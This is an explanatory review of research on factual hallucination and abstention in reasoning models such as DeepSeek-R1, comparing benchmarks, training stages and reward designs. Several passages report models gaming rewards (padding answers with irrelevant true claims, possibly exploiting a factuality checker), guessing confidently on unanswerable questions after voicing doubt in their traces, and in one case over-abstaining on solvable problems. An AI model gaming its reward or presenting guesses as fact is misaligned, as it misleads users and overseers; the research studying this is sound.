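Vectara's test supplies a document and measures how closely a model keeps to it. Without a document, a model has to answer from memory and risks factual hallucination, which is presenting a false statement as fact. Two studies from May 2025 tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1 for factual hallucination and reached opposite conclusions. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that models hallucinate more after reasoning training. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that R1 recalled more facts than V3, and that reasoning models generally did worse only if their training had skipped a stage.

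The evidence and later work suggest that R1 is better than V3 at recalling a single fact on request, but less reliable in long answers. Rewarding correct answers doesn't seem to destroy knowledge, since DeepSeek's own scores on SimpleQA, an English test of factual recall, rose in every round of RL.

### Five tests and what they count

Li and Ng used TruthfulQA, HaluEval-QA and HalluQA. Yao and colleagues used SimpleQA and TriviaQA. All scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

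| Test | What the model does | What the score counts | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Answers 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions | Truthful answers, according to a fine-tuned GPT-3 | 53.0 | 45.2 |
| HaluEval-QA | Chooses between two supplied answers to each of 10,000 questions | Correct choices | 70.6 | 51.8 |
| HalluQA | Answers 450 questions in Chinese | Truthful answers, according to GPT-4 | 59.1 | 51.1 |
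| SimpleQA | Answers 4,326 short questions selected to be hard for GPT-4 | Correct answers, according to Qwen3-32B | 23.8 | 28.5 |
| TriviaQA | Answers 17,944 trivia questions | Correct answers, according to Qwen3-32B | 76.8 | 79.0 |

HaluEval-QA tests whether a model can judge an answer, which is a different skill from producing one. A model that never invents a false birthplace for a painter might still pick the wrong birthplace from a list of two.

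Accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA isn't a hallucination rate either, because a model that declines to answer is also counted as not correct. A model that guesses more often can be more accurate and still make more false statements. The grading instructions that Yao and colleagues used have a separate category for unattempted questions, but the paper reports only the share of correct answers.

Unlike SimpleQA, TruthfulQA credits a noncommittal reply such as "I have no comment" as truthful. If R1 guesses more often than V3, it could score higher on SimpleQA and lower on TruthfulQA even if both models know the same facts. Neither study reports how often the two models declined to answer, so this explanation is speculative.

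### Doubts about the rise in hallucination

Li and Ng compared six pairs of models: V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with QwQ-32B, and four smaller chat models with models distilled from R1. The reasoning model did worse in every pair, but the size of some drops is suspicious.

HaluEval-QA offers two options per question, so guessing should score about 50%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 11.6%, and even the chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 38.4%. Picking the wrong answer 88% of the time would require distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. More likely, many responses were unusable. The prompt required the choice to be inside special answer tags, and a response that omitted them or ended early may have been counted as wrong.

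Two of the pairs also don't share a base model. Li and Ng compared R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with general-purpose Qwen2.5 chat models, but DeepSeek built both distilled models on Qwen2.5-Math, a version specialised in mathematics. That specialisation may explain some of the distilled models' gaps in factual knowledge. It can't explain all of them, because the two models built on Llama-3.1-8B share a base, and the distilled one scored 8.8% on TruthfulQA while the chat model scored 26.4%.

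The sampling temperature may have added to the losses. Li and Ng ran all the models at a temperature of 1.0, whereas DeepSeek and Yao and colleagues ran R1 at 0.6. A reasoning model writes far more words before it answers, so the extra randomness has more chances to cause an error.

In Li and Ng's results for OpenAI's models, by contrast, the reasoning model o1 beat the chat model GPT-4o on all three tests, by 3 to 8 points. OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the two models to treat them as versions of the same base model, but the result shows that a reasoning model doesn't have to do badly on these tests.

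Li and Ng read 200 of R1's wrong answers to HaluEval-QA questions that V3 had answered correctly. The most common cause of error was a mistake in the reasoning. In other cases, the reasoning was sound but the answer contradicted it, or R1 reached the right answer and then abandoned it after further reasoning. Because the sample included only questions that V3 got right, it can't show how often reasoning helped R1 avoid a mistake that V3 made.

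### Which kinds of training lost accuracy

Yao and colleagues sorted reasoning models by how their developers had trained them. These are some of their results, with the comparison model's score first:

| Reasoning model | Reasoning training | Compared with | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | SFT and RL | V3 (chat) | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | SFT and RL | The same model, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
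| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | Its base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | Its base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero (7B) | RL only | Its base model | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | RL only | Its base model | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT only | Its base model | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SFT only | Its base model | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

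All four models trained with both a cold start and RL gained accuracy on both tests. The models trained with only RL or only SFT each lost accuracy on at least one test. Yao and colleagues conclude that the full sequence reduces hallucination and that leaving out either stage increases it.

The comparison models differ from group to group, which weakens that conclusion. Yao and colleagues compared every RL-only and SFT-only model with what they list as its base model, but compared three of the four fully trained models with a chat model or the same model's non-thinking mode. Chat training can change how well a model recalls facts. In Li and Ng's tests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored slightly lower than its base on TruthfulQA and much lower on HaluEval-QA. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the only fully trained model compared with its base, gained less than 3 points on each test.

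Hu and colleagues compare the two studies in their survey and consider it unsettled whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more.

### DeepSeek's SimpleQA scores, stage by stage

DeepSeek's own SimpleQA results provide a better test of the pattern, because all seven models come from one base:

| Model | How DeepSeek made it | SimpleQA, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining only | 20.1 |
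| V3 | V3-Base + chat training | 24.9 |
| R1-Zero | V3-Base + RL for accuracy and format | 30.3 |
| R1 Dev1 | V3-Base + cold start | 17.8 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 + reasoning RL | 28.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | V3-Base + SFT on 800,000 examples | 24.9 |
| R1 | Dev3 + RL, with preference rewards in the last 400 steps | 30.1 |

Every round of RL raised the score, by 10.2 points for R1-Zero, 10.4 for Dev2 and 5.2 for R1. Only the cold start lowered it, by 2.3 points from V3-Base's score. (On a Chinese version of the test, the last round of RL lowered the score by about 3 points.) Dev1 already wrote reasoning traces, so the traces alone didn't produce the gain from RL. The model seems to have learned during RL to use them better, or to attempt more questions.

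R1-Zero contradicts the pattern that Yao and colleagues found. It had RL without a cold start, yet it gained 10 points over its base model and slightly outscored the finished R1. Dev3 also fits the pattern poorly, because it had SFT without RL and still beat V3-Base by almost 5 points. A difference in grading is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because DeepSeek's scores for V3 and R1, which both groups tested, are only 1 to 2 points higher than those of Yao and colleagues.

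Model size is one possible explanation. R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, while the RL-only models that Yao and colleagues tested have 7 or 32 billion. On TriviaQA, the two 7-billion-parameter models lost 30 and 20 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model lost 6. But the 32-billion-parameter model lost the most on SimpleQA, and three models from three developers are too few to show whether size is the cause.

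Prompt format may matter as much. Yao and colleagues put three worked examples before each question so that the base models would answer in the right form, and gave the other models the same examples. Worked examples suit a base model, which continues the pattern in its prompt, but may hurt a model whose RL used a single fixed template without examples. DeepSeek had found that they consistently made R1 worse.

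The weights also suggest that the RL-only models still had the knowledge. Yao and colleagues found that training moved DeepMath-Zero's weights, on average, only about an eightieth as far as those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Yet DeepMath-Zero gave 37% fewer correct TriviaQA answers than its base model, while the distilled model gave only 9% fewer. Such a small change is more likely to have altered how the model answers than to have erased a third of the trivia it knew.

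Dev3's gain needs a different explanation, because the same 800,000 examples that raised its score were also used to train the distilled models that lost accuracy. The examples came from other models built on V3-Base, so they mostly contained facts that Dev3 could already have learned. A small Llama model trained on them is being taught to produce confident statements about things it never learned. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encouraged hallucination. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on R1's data.

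### Loops, mismatched answers and misplaced confidence

Yao and colleagues looked through wrong answers for two faults. In "flaw repetition", the model goes over the same mistaken line of thought until it runs out of space. In "think-answer mismatch", the final answer contradicts the trace. A language model did the labelling, and these are the percentages of wrong answers with each fault:

| Model | Training | Repetition: SimpleQA | Repetition: TriviaQA | Mismatch: SimpleQA | Mismatch: TriviaQA |
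|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT and RL | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| A 7B distilled Qwen model | SFT only | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In one case, DeepMath-Zero tried to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon* but kept repeating an invented quotation about fear and never gave an answer. This counts against its accuracy, but a user who reads only final answers would see no false statement, so part of the measured loss isn't hallucination in the ordinary sense.

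In another, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a 1920s jazz group. It settled on Freddie Keppard in its trace but answered Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, so the trace and the answer were both wrong.

These faults explain only part of the lost accuracy. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong. If 19% of those wrong answers had one fault or the other, the faults account for at most about 12 of the 20 points lost, because the model would have gotten some of those questions wrong anyway.

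The study also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and treated the share of responses that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. If a well-calibrated model gives the same answer eight times out of ten, that answer should be right about 80% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B, down from 0.146 for its base. The gap grew by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, by 0.073 for the distilled model Qwen3-14B, and by 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B.

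They then trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. They report that RL-only and SFT-only models had partly lost this information. The published numbers can't support that claim, because nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's probe accuracy is listed as 15.5%, but always predicting that the model would be wrong would have scored about 84.5%.

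### How a reasoning trace can help recall

A question like "Who was the tenth king of Nepal?" leaves nothing to work out, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, by asking each question up to 100 times with reasoning on and up to 100 times with it off. Every model was more likely to get at least one attempt right with reasoning on, for both sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B on a corrected version of SimpleQA, reasoning nearly doubled that chance at some numbers of attempts.

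Part of the benefit came from producing more tokens. When the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less. Each token gives the model another round of computation before it answers, but the benefit began to fall once the filler passed about 2,000 tokens.

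The rest came from recalling related facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash got the tenth king of Nepal wrong without reasoning, but got him right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. When Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the others to the model with reasoning switched off, most of the benefit remained.

False facts in a trace lower accuracy in the same way. On SimpleQA, traces in which every checked fact was true led to a correct answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. The gap remained when the team compared traces for the same question, so it was not only because hard questions can produce both false facts and wrong answers.

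*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports similar benefits in newer models. Thinking improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3. It recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but couldn't recall directly, and helped far less with facts they had never stored.

These experiments on hybrid models show the effect of writing a trace, not of reasoning training, but they suggest a plausible reason why R1 beats V3 on SimpleQA. They also suggest why a small model might not benefit, since it has fewer true facts to prompt itself with.

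### Long answers contain more false claims

The results differ when the model decides how much to say. Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, took open-ended requests from six collections, such as "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name, and gave them to models. An automatic tool called VeriScore split each answer into separate factual claims and used Google Search to look for evidence for each one. Factual precision is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

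| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to its chat counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six collections. QwQ provided more supported facts along with more mistakes, but R1 provided fewer supported facts than V3. A GPT-4o judge still rated the reasoning models' answers more helpful, by a wide margin in QwQ's case. The unsupported claims evidently didn't lower its assessment enough to change the result.

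R1 can therefore beat V3 on SimpleQA and still write less reliable biographies. Each SimpleQA question asks for one fact, and the trace helps the model find it. In a biography, the model can keep adding dates, prizes and colleagues, and the correctness reward doesn't discourage it from including ones it only partly recalls. Vectara's summaries are consistent with this, because R1 tended to add unrequested details.

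Chen and colleagues suggest that the cause is RL concentrated on mathematics and programming, with little attention to facts. They compared only finished models, so R1's preference rewards and SFT data are equally possible causes. Running VeriScore on R1-Zero and the Dev models would help separate these causes. VeriScore may also underrate obscure claims, since it counts a true statement against the model if a web search can't confirm it.

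### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng offer a mathematical explanation of why rewarding correct answers should cause hallucination. They consider a model that answers a question correctly with probability p and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

**Unstable updates.** Their first theorem gives the variance of the training signal from one response, where y\* is a correct answer to question x:

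$$\operatorname{Var}(g) \approx p(1-p)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)\rVert^2$$

They say that this variance is extremely high when p is small. In fact, p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p does. What grows is the variance relative to the square of the average signal, which is (1 − p)/p:

| p | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 |
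| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 99 |

When correct responses are rare, the model usually learns nothing and occasionally gets a large update. GRPO reduces this problem by sampling a group of responses, but if each response has a 1% chance of being correct, a group of 16 still has only a 15% chance of containing a correct one. This noise makes learning slow and erratic, but it doesn't favour false statements over true ones.

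**Forced randomness.** The second theorem says that the model must keep its entropy, the randomness of its choices, above some minimum in order to find correct answers, and that this randomness leads to hallucination. The proof assumes that every unexplored answer keeps at least a small fixed probability. A successful search might need that, but the reward doesn't enforce it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which entropy collapses during ordinary RL, and Mistral had to take deliberate steps to keep Magistral's entropy up. (Elsewhere in the same survey, Hu and colleagues repeat Li and Ng's entropy explanation without mentioning the conflict.)

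According to the third theorem, a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no reward, so training does not push it to change. This is correct, and GRPO has the same limitation when every response in a group fails. This limitation explains why RL may leave an existing mistake uncorrected, but not why RL would create a new one.

All three theorems concern questions that the model sees in training. Li and Ng would need to show that some habit carries over from practice at algebra to explain why it would make a model worse at naming jazz musicians. The theorems also don't apply directly to the four distilled models in their comparison, which had no RL, and they fit poorly with the 10-point gains that DeepSeek measured after RL on reasoning questions. A readiness to guess is a more promising candidate for a habit that carries over, since declining to answer never scores higher than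 guessing under the correctness reward.

### Rewarding true statements along the way

Li and Ng's remedy doesn't depend on the theorems. Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO) adds a reward for the truth of each sentence in the reasoning. The training set combined about 8,000 mathematics problems with 2,000 questions that came with relevant passages from Wikipedia. For those questions, a checker compared each sentence with the passages and gave it +1 if they supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the score for the answer plus the average score of the N sentences:

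$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

FSPO also changes the advantage of individual sentences. Ordinary GRPO reinforces a false sentence in a successful response as much as the rest of the response. If the response has an advantage of +1.73, FSPO gives the tokens of a contradicted sentence −1.73 instead. It likewise reinforces a true sentence in a failed response instead of penalizing it.

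| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 | 48.0 | 39.5 | 35.7 |
| The same model after FSPO | 58.4 | 83.0 | 52.0 | 75.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 | 36.7 | 12.2 | 33.1 |
| The same model after FSPO | 41.1 | 67.1 | 42.0 | 68.3 |

The models improved on mathematics and on all three hallucination tests. Some of the improvement probably comes from practice with the format, because training and testing used the same answer tags. HaluEval-QA's questions also come from HotpotQA, one of the collections used in training. A model trained with ordinary GRPO on the same data had both advantages too, and FSPO still did better on HaluEval-QA and mathematics. The checker was Vectara's HHEM, and the model could in principle learn to exploit its mistakes. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies a similar step-by-step reward to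 small reasoning models, aiming to keep their reasoning faithful to a source.

Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the truth of the final answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT on reasoning traces, then with GRPO using a fast version of VeriScore. Precision on the six collections rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 29.0.

Such a reward easily goes wrong, as it did in their early attempts. For the question "Who is Leon Wildes?", one version of the model generated an answer identifying Wildes as an immigration attorney, followed by a long list of true statements about immigration law. Rewarding both precision and the number of true claims raised precision to 74.5%, but a judge preferred the original model's answers 63% of the time. The team solved this by adding a reward for answers that a language model rated better than the original model's.

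The algorithm DeepSeek used for R1 made this model's long answers more accurate when the reward accounted for factual accuracy. This is strong evidence that neither RL nor long reasoning inevitably makes a model less truthful, although the tests used a version of VeriScore too and no people checked the results.

### Results from newer models

Later comparisons mostly find small differences between reasoning and chat versions of large models. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) used obscure questions such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League. DeepSeek's updated models, V3-0324 and R1-0528, scored within 3 points of each other on every measure, and the two modes of V3.1 scored within 4. Scores varied by about as much when the researchers repeated the test.

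*HalluWorld* (2026) asked two models from that year about a simulated grid world whose true state the researchers knew, so it measured false statements but not memory. GPT-5.5 hallucinated in about 5% of cases whether its reasoning was off, low, medium or high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting, and its error rate on questions about cause and effect rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

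Small reasoning models still do much worse than their chat-trained counterparts on tasks where models are likely to make something up. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested whether models invent software tools or misuse irrelevant ones. When no suitable tool was available, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct hallucinated in 62.5% of cases and its R1-distilled counterpart in 96.3%. RL on reasoning tasks that involved no tools also raised the rate, so in this case the effect of training did carry over to an unrelated task.

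*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) removes memory as a factor by asking models about more than 60,000 plausible names invented for things that don't exist, such as "entermolecule chemistry". Any description a model gives is false, so the only good response is to say that the thing is unknown. Reasoning models often had higher failure rates than smaller general-purpose models.

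## Questions without an answer: admitting ignorance before and after reasoning training

Questions that can't be answered as written come from ordinary users as well as from tests like PhantomBench, which uses invented names. Someone might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without mentioning the dog's weight. A careful model asks for the weight instead of assuming one and naming a dose.

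In most tests, reasoning models abstain on unanswerable questions less often than comparable chat models. Reasoning training contributes to this by rewarding correct answers and by using questions that nearly all have an answer. Changing either the reward or the questions can restore much of the abstention.

### When guessing pays

Under a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever p is above zero.

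Now suppose a wrong answer costs c points. A guess then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, and it beats abstaining when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 1/2 when c = 1 and 3/4 when c = 3. At 60% confidence, answering gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when c = 1 but loses an average of 0.6 points when c = 3, so the model should abstain when c = 3.

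*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes training models with this reward and setting the penalty according to the stakes. Its examples are 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where answering pays only above 99% confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) recommends a similar rule for tests, whose instructions would state the confidence t that an answer requires. The matching penalty is t/(1 − t), or 9 points for a target of 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a target of 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

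If a question has no answer, p is zero and even the plain reward doesn't favour a guess. But developers seldom include such questions in reasoning RL, because grading requires a reference answer. On the solvable problems they do include, "I don't know" always earns 0 and other responses often earn 1, so training makes abstention rarer. The experiments below test whether abstention also becomes rarer on questions without an answer.

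### Refusals before and after RL

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested four small models before and after RL on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Two were base models and two were chat models. Every question came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in a box if the model didn't know the answer. The team used three sets of unanswerable questions:

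- 600 mathematical word problems from a collection called UMWP
- 1,032 factual questions from a collection called SelfAware, such as "where are all aliens located?"
- 246 competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable, all checked by people

In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The original says the integers start at 1. Without that fact, the erased number could be 37 (if the integers run from 27 to 44) or 21 (if they run from 18 to 52). After ordinary RL, a model assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

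Refusals fell in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before RL and 8% after. No SFT or preference training came between the two measurements, so this is unusually direct evidence that RL with a right-or-wrong reward reduces abstention. However, the models rarely abstained to begin with, averaging between 0% and 20%. The team also accepted only an exact, boxed "I don't know", so a response that explained what was missing would have counted as a failure.

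Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which "I don't know" earned the full reward. On solvable problems it still earned nothing. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model refused after ordinary RL and after RL with the new mixture:

| Model | UMWP: ordinary | UMWP: mixture | Altered problems: ordinary | Altered problems: mixture | SelfAware: ordinary | SelfAware: mixture |
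|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1 | 81 | 1 | 73 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 2 | 90 | 9 | 99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 0 | 75 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 35 |

The smallest model needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems before it refused reliably. A mixture with 1% did little for any of them.

The training that increased refusals also lowered accuracy on solvable problems. With the 10% mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school problems fell from 90% to 85%. With half the training problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%.

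All the solvable test questions were mathematical, which leaves some doubt about the SelfAware results. A model that refuses 99% of unanswerable factual questions may have learned to recognise them, or it may refuse most factual questions, including ones it could answer.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others depend on opinion or on events after the model's training. In the rest, the context lacks a key detail or the user's meaning is unclear. The team made some of the mathematics and science questions by deleting all but the final sentence of a standard problem.

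Here abstention includes asking for clarification, correcting a false premise and answering with suitable caveats. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses and matched human labels 88% of the time.

The table compares reasoning models with the chat models they came from. It also shows Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after its RL stage. Abstention is the percentage of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained.

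| Models compared | Added training | Accuracy, % | Abstention, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-70B | SFT on R1's examples | 78 → 81 | 66 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and s1.1-32B | SFT on reasoning traces | 75 → 80 | 71 → 43 |
| Tülu 3 8B before and after RL | RL with automatic checks | 74 → 75 | 53 → 51 |
| Tülu 3 70B before and after RL | RL with automatic checks | 79 → 79 | 67 → 66 |

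Kirichenko and colleagues report that reasoning training reduced abstention by an average of 24 percentage points. That figure comes entirely from the two distilled models, which had no reinforcement learning (RL). Where the team could isolate the effect of RL, abstention fell by only 1 or 2 points.

The small loss doesn't show that RL is harmless. Tülu's RL stage was modest and didn't lead it to produce long reasoning like R1's. Its SFT data also included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of AbstentionBench's sources, which may have helped it keep abstaining. But the results do show that training on a reasoning model's traces can cause a large loss without any outcome reward.

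Preference training seems to help models admit ignorance. DPO, the stage before RL, raised abstention by 10 points in both Tülu models. A chat model may therefore abstain more than the reasoning-trained version of the same base model partly because it learned more from preferences.

Longer reasoning traces don't seem to help models abstain. When s1.1 could reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy rose, but it abstained no more often on altered GSM8K problems and less often on UMWP.

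### Doubt in the trace, certainty in the answer

Fan and colleagues tested four models built on Qwen2.5-32B. One set of questions had 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as "What is the value of ln(a + b)?" The other had 300 word problems with mismatched endings. In one, Paco eats some cookies and the question is how many pencils "she" has. These are the percentages on which each model abstained:

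| Model | Post-training | Formulas | Mismatched problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Chat training | 44.0 | 98.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | SFT on R1's examples | 42.0 | 88.3 |
| s1.1-32B | SFT on reasoning traces | 18.0 | 57.0 |
| QwQ-32B | Cold start and two stages of RL | 0.0 | 56.3 |

QwQ did worst on both sets, though the gap between the two distilled models shows how much the results depend on the particular examples. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained more often than its chat model GPT-4o on both sets, with rates of 78% and 70% on the formulas. In AbstentionBench, o1 scored slightly lower than GPT-4o, at 66% to 69%. A reasoning model can evidently be about as willing to abstain as a chat model.

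Reasoning models often express doubt that a question can be solved and then answer it anyway. Fan and colleagues removed a necessary number from GSM8K problems and found that R1 expressed this doubt in 95.5% of its traces, usually within the first few steps, but abstained in only 16.5% of its answers. When asked only "What is the value of a?", R1 reasoned for several minutes and answered 2.

Some of this doubt could be style, since DeepSeek's annotators had given R1's traces a hesitant voice, but R1 was clearly also reacting to the missing number. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" appeared about 45 times in its average response to an altered problem and about 4 times when the problem was complete, though responses to altered problems were only two to three times as long.

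Kirichenko and colleagues also found more uncertainty in traces than in final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable. The models often then supply the missing fact themselves. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) describes cases in which the user gave R1 no goal, and R1 made one up in the first paragraph of its trace and pursued it.

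### Reasoning models tested in 2026

Newer open models still have the problem. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared chat and reasoning versions of six models, including Qwen3-32B, Olmo 3.1 32B and Phi-4-mini. They warned every model in the prompt that information might be missing. Overall, the chat versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the reasoning versions.

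Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the difference. But their main comparison is the gap between the two scores, which would also widen if a model only became better at answering. The traces are more informative, because they show that the models identified what was missing within about the first quarter of a trace and then kept reasoning. In the same study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones.

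*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models solved about nine in ten of the solvable problems but abstained on only 47% and 48% of the unanswerable ones. Both rates are well above R1's 16.5%, but the two tests used different mixtures of questions. In its reasoning trace, Qwen3-4B identified what was missing in nearly four out of five unanswerable cases, but it still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of the cases where it had done so.

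Adding two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to answer if it could and abstain if it couldn't, raised Qwen3-4B's abstention rate from 47% to 75%. The model therefore already had much of the ability to abstain. Both 2026 studies used models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, so the largest current models may behave differently.

### The reward or the training questions?

A model trained only on solvable problems might learn to treat every problem as solvable, whatever the training method. If so, the cause is the training data rather than RL itself.

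Song and colleagues' mixture supports this view, because the same RL algorithm that had nearly eliminated refusals taught three of the four models to refuse most unanswerable questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues found something similar when they used GRPO to train four reasoning models on a mixture with about 60% unanswerable questions. They rewarded only correct responses, and counted abstaining as the correct response to an unanswerable question. Abstention rose, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about 2 points.

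Training with another reward, which penalises any reasoning after the model first notices missing information, improved abstention by about 15 points on average and made traces 44% shorter. The plain reward, which lacks this penalty, also improved abstention, so the penalty mainly explains the shorter traces.

Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on one problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call. The problem included the rate after the sixteenth minute but not the initial rate. The model wrote 32 responses at each step, and training moved its next-token probabilities towards those of a frozen copy whose prompt included the two-sentence instruction about abstaining. After ten steps, the model abstained on 86% of unanswerable test questions without the instruction. When Li and Gu repeated the training with the initial rate restored, a change of one sentence, the figure stayed at 46%.

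This method is self-distillation rather than RL, but it shows how much a missing premise in the training data can matter. It changed the model's behavior more than its ability to detect unanswerable problems. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity distinguished solvable from unanswerable problems equally well before and after training. Training also made the model a little too cautious. It wrongly abstained on 3.2% of solvable problems, up from none.

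How often a model abstains after training still depends on the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) compared two rewards for factual questions, both with GRPO. When abstaining earned the same reward as a wrong answer, the model quickly stopped abstaining almost entirely. When abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1, the model continued to abstain.

Adding unanswerable questions can't always replace a reward like this. When a developer makes a mathematics problem unanswerable by deleting a premise, the right response is the same for every model. But the question of who founded a 1920s jazz band has an answer, and whether a model should abstain depends on what that model knows.

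### Training with penalties and stated confidence

GRPO shows why it works to penalise errors but not abstentions. Suppose a group has one correct response, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers:

| Response | Advantage if errors earn 0 | Advantage if errors earn −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Each wrong answer | −0.58 | −0.90 |

With the penalty, "I don't know" earns a higher reward than a wrong answer, so training slightly encourages it. If the other three responses were all wrong, "I don't know" would have an advantage of +1.73 with the penalty, whereas all four responses would have an advantage of zero without it.

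*TIAR* (2026) points out that this reward sets the threshold at 50% for every question. In its alternative, the reward for abstaining depends on how often the model's other attempts succeed, ranging from +1 when they all fail to −1 when they all succeed.

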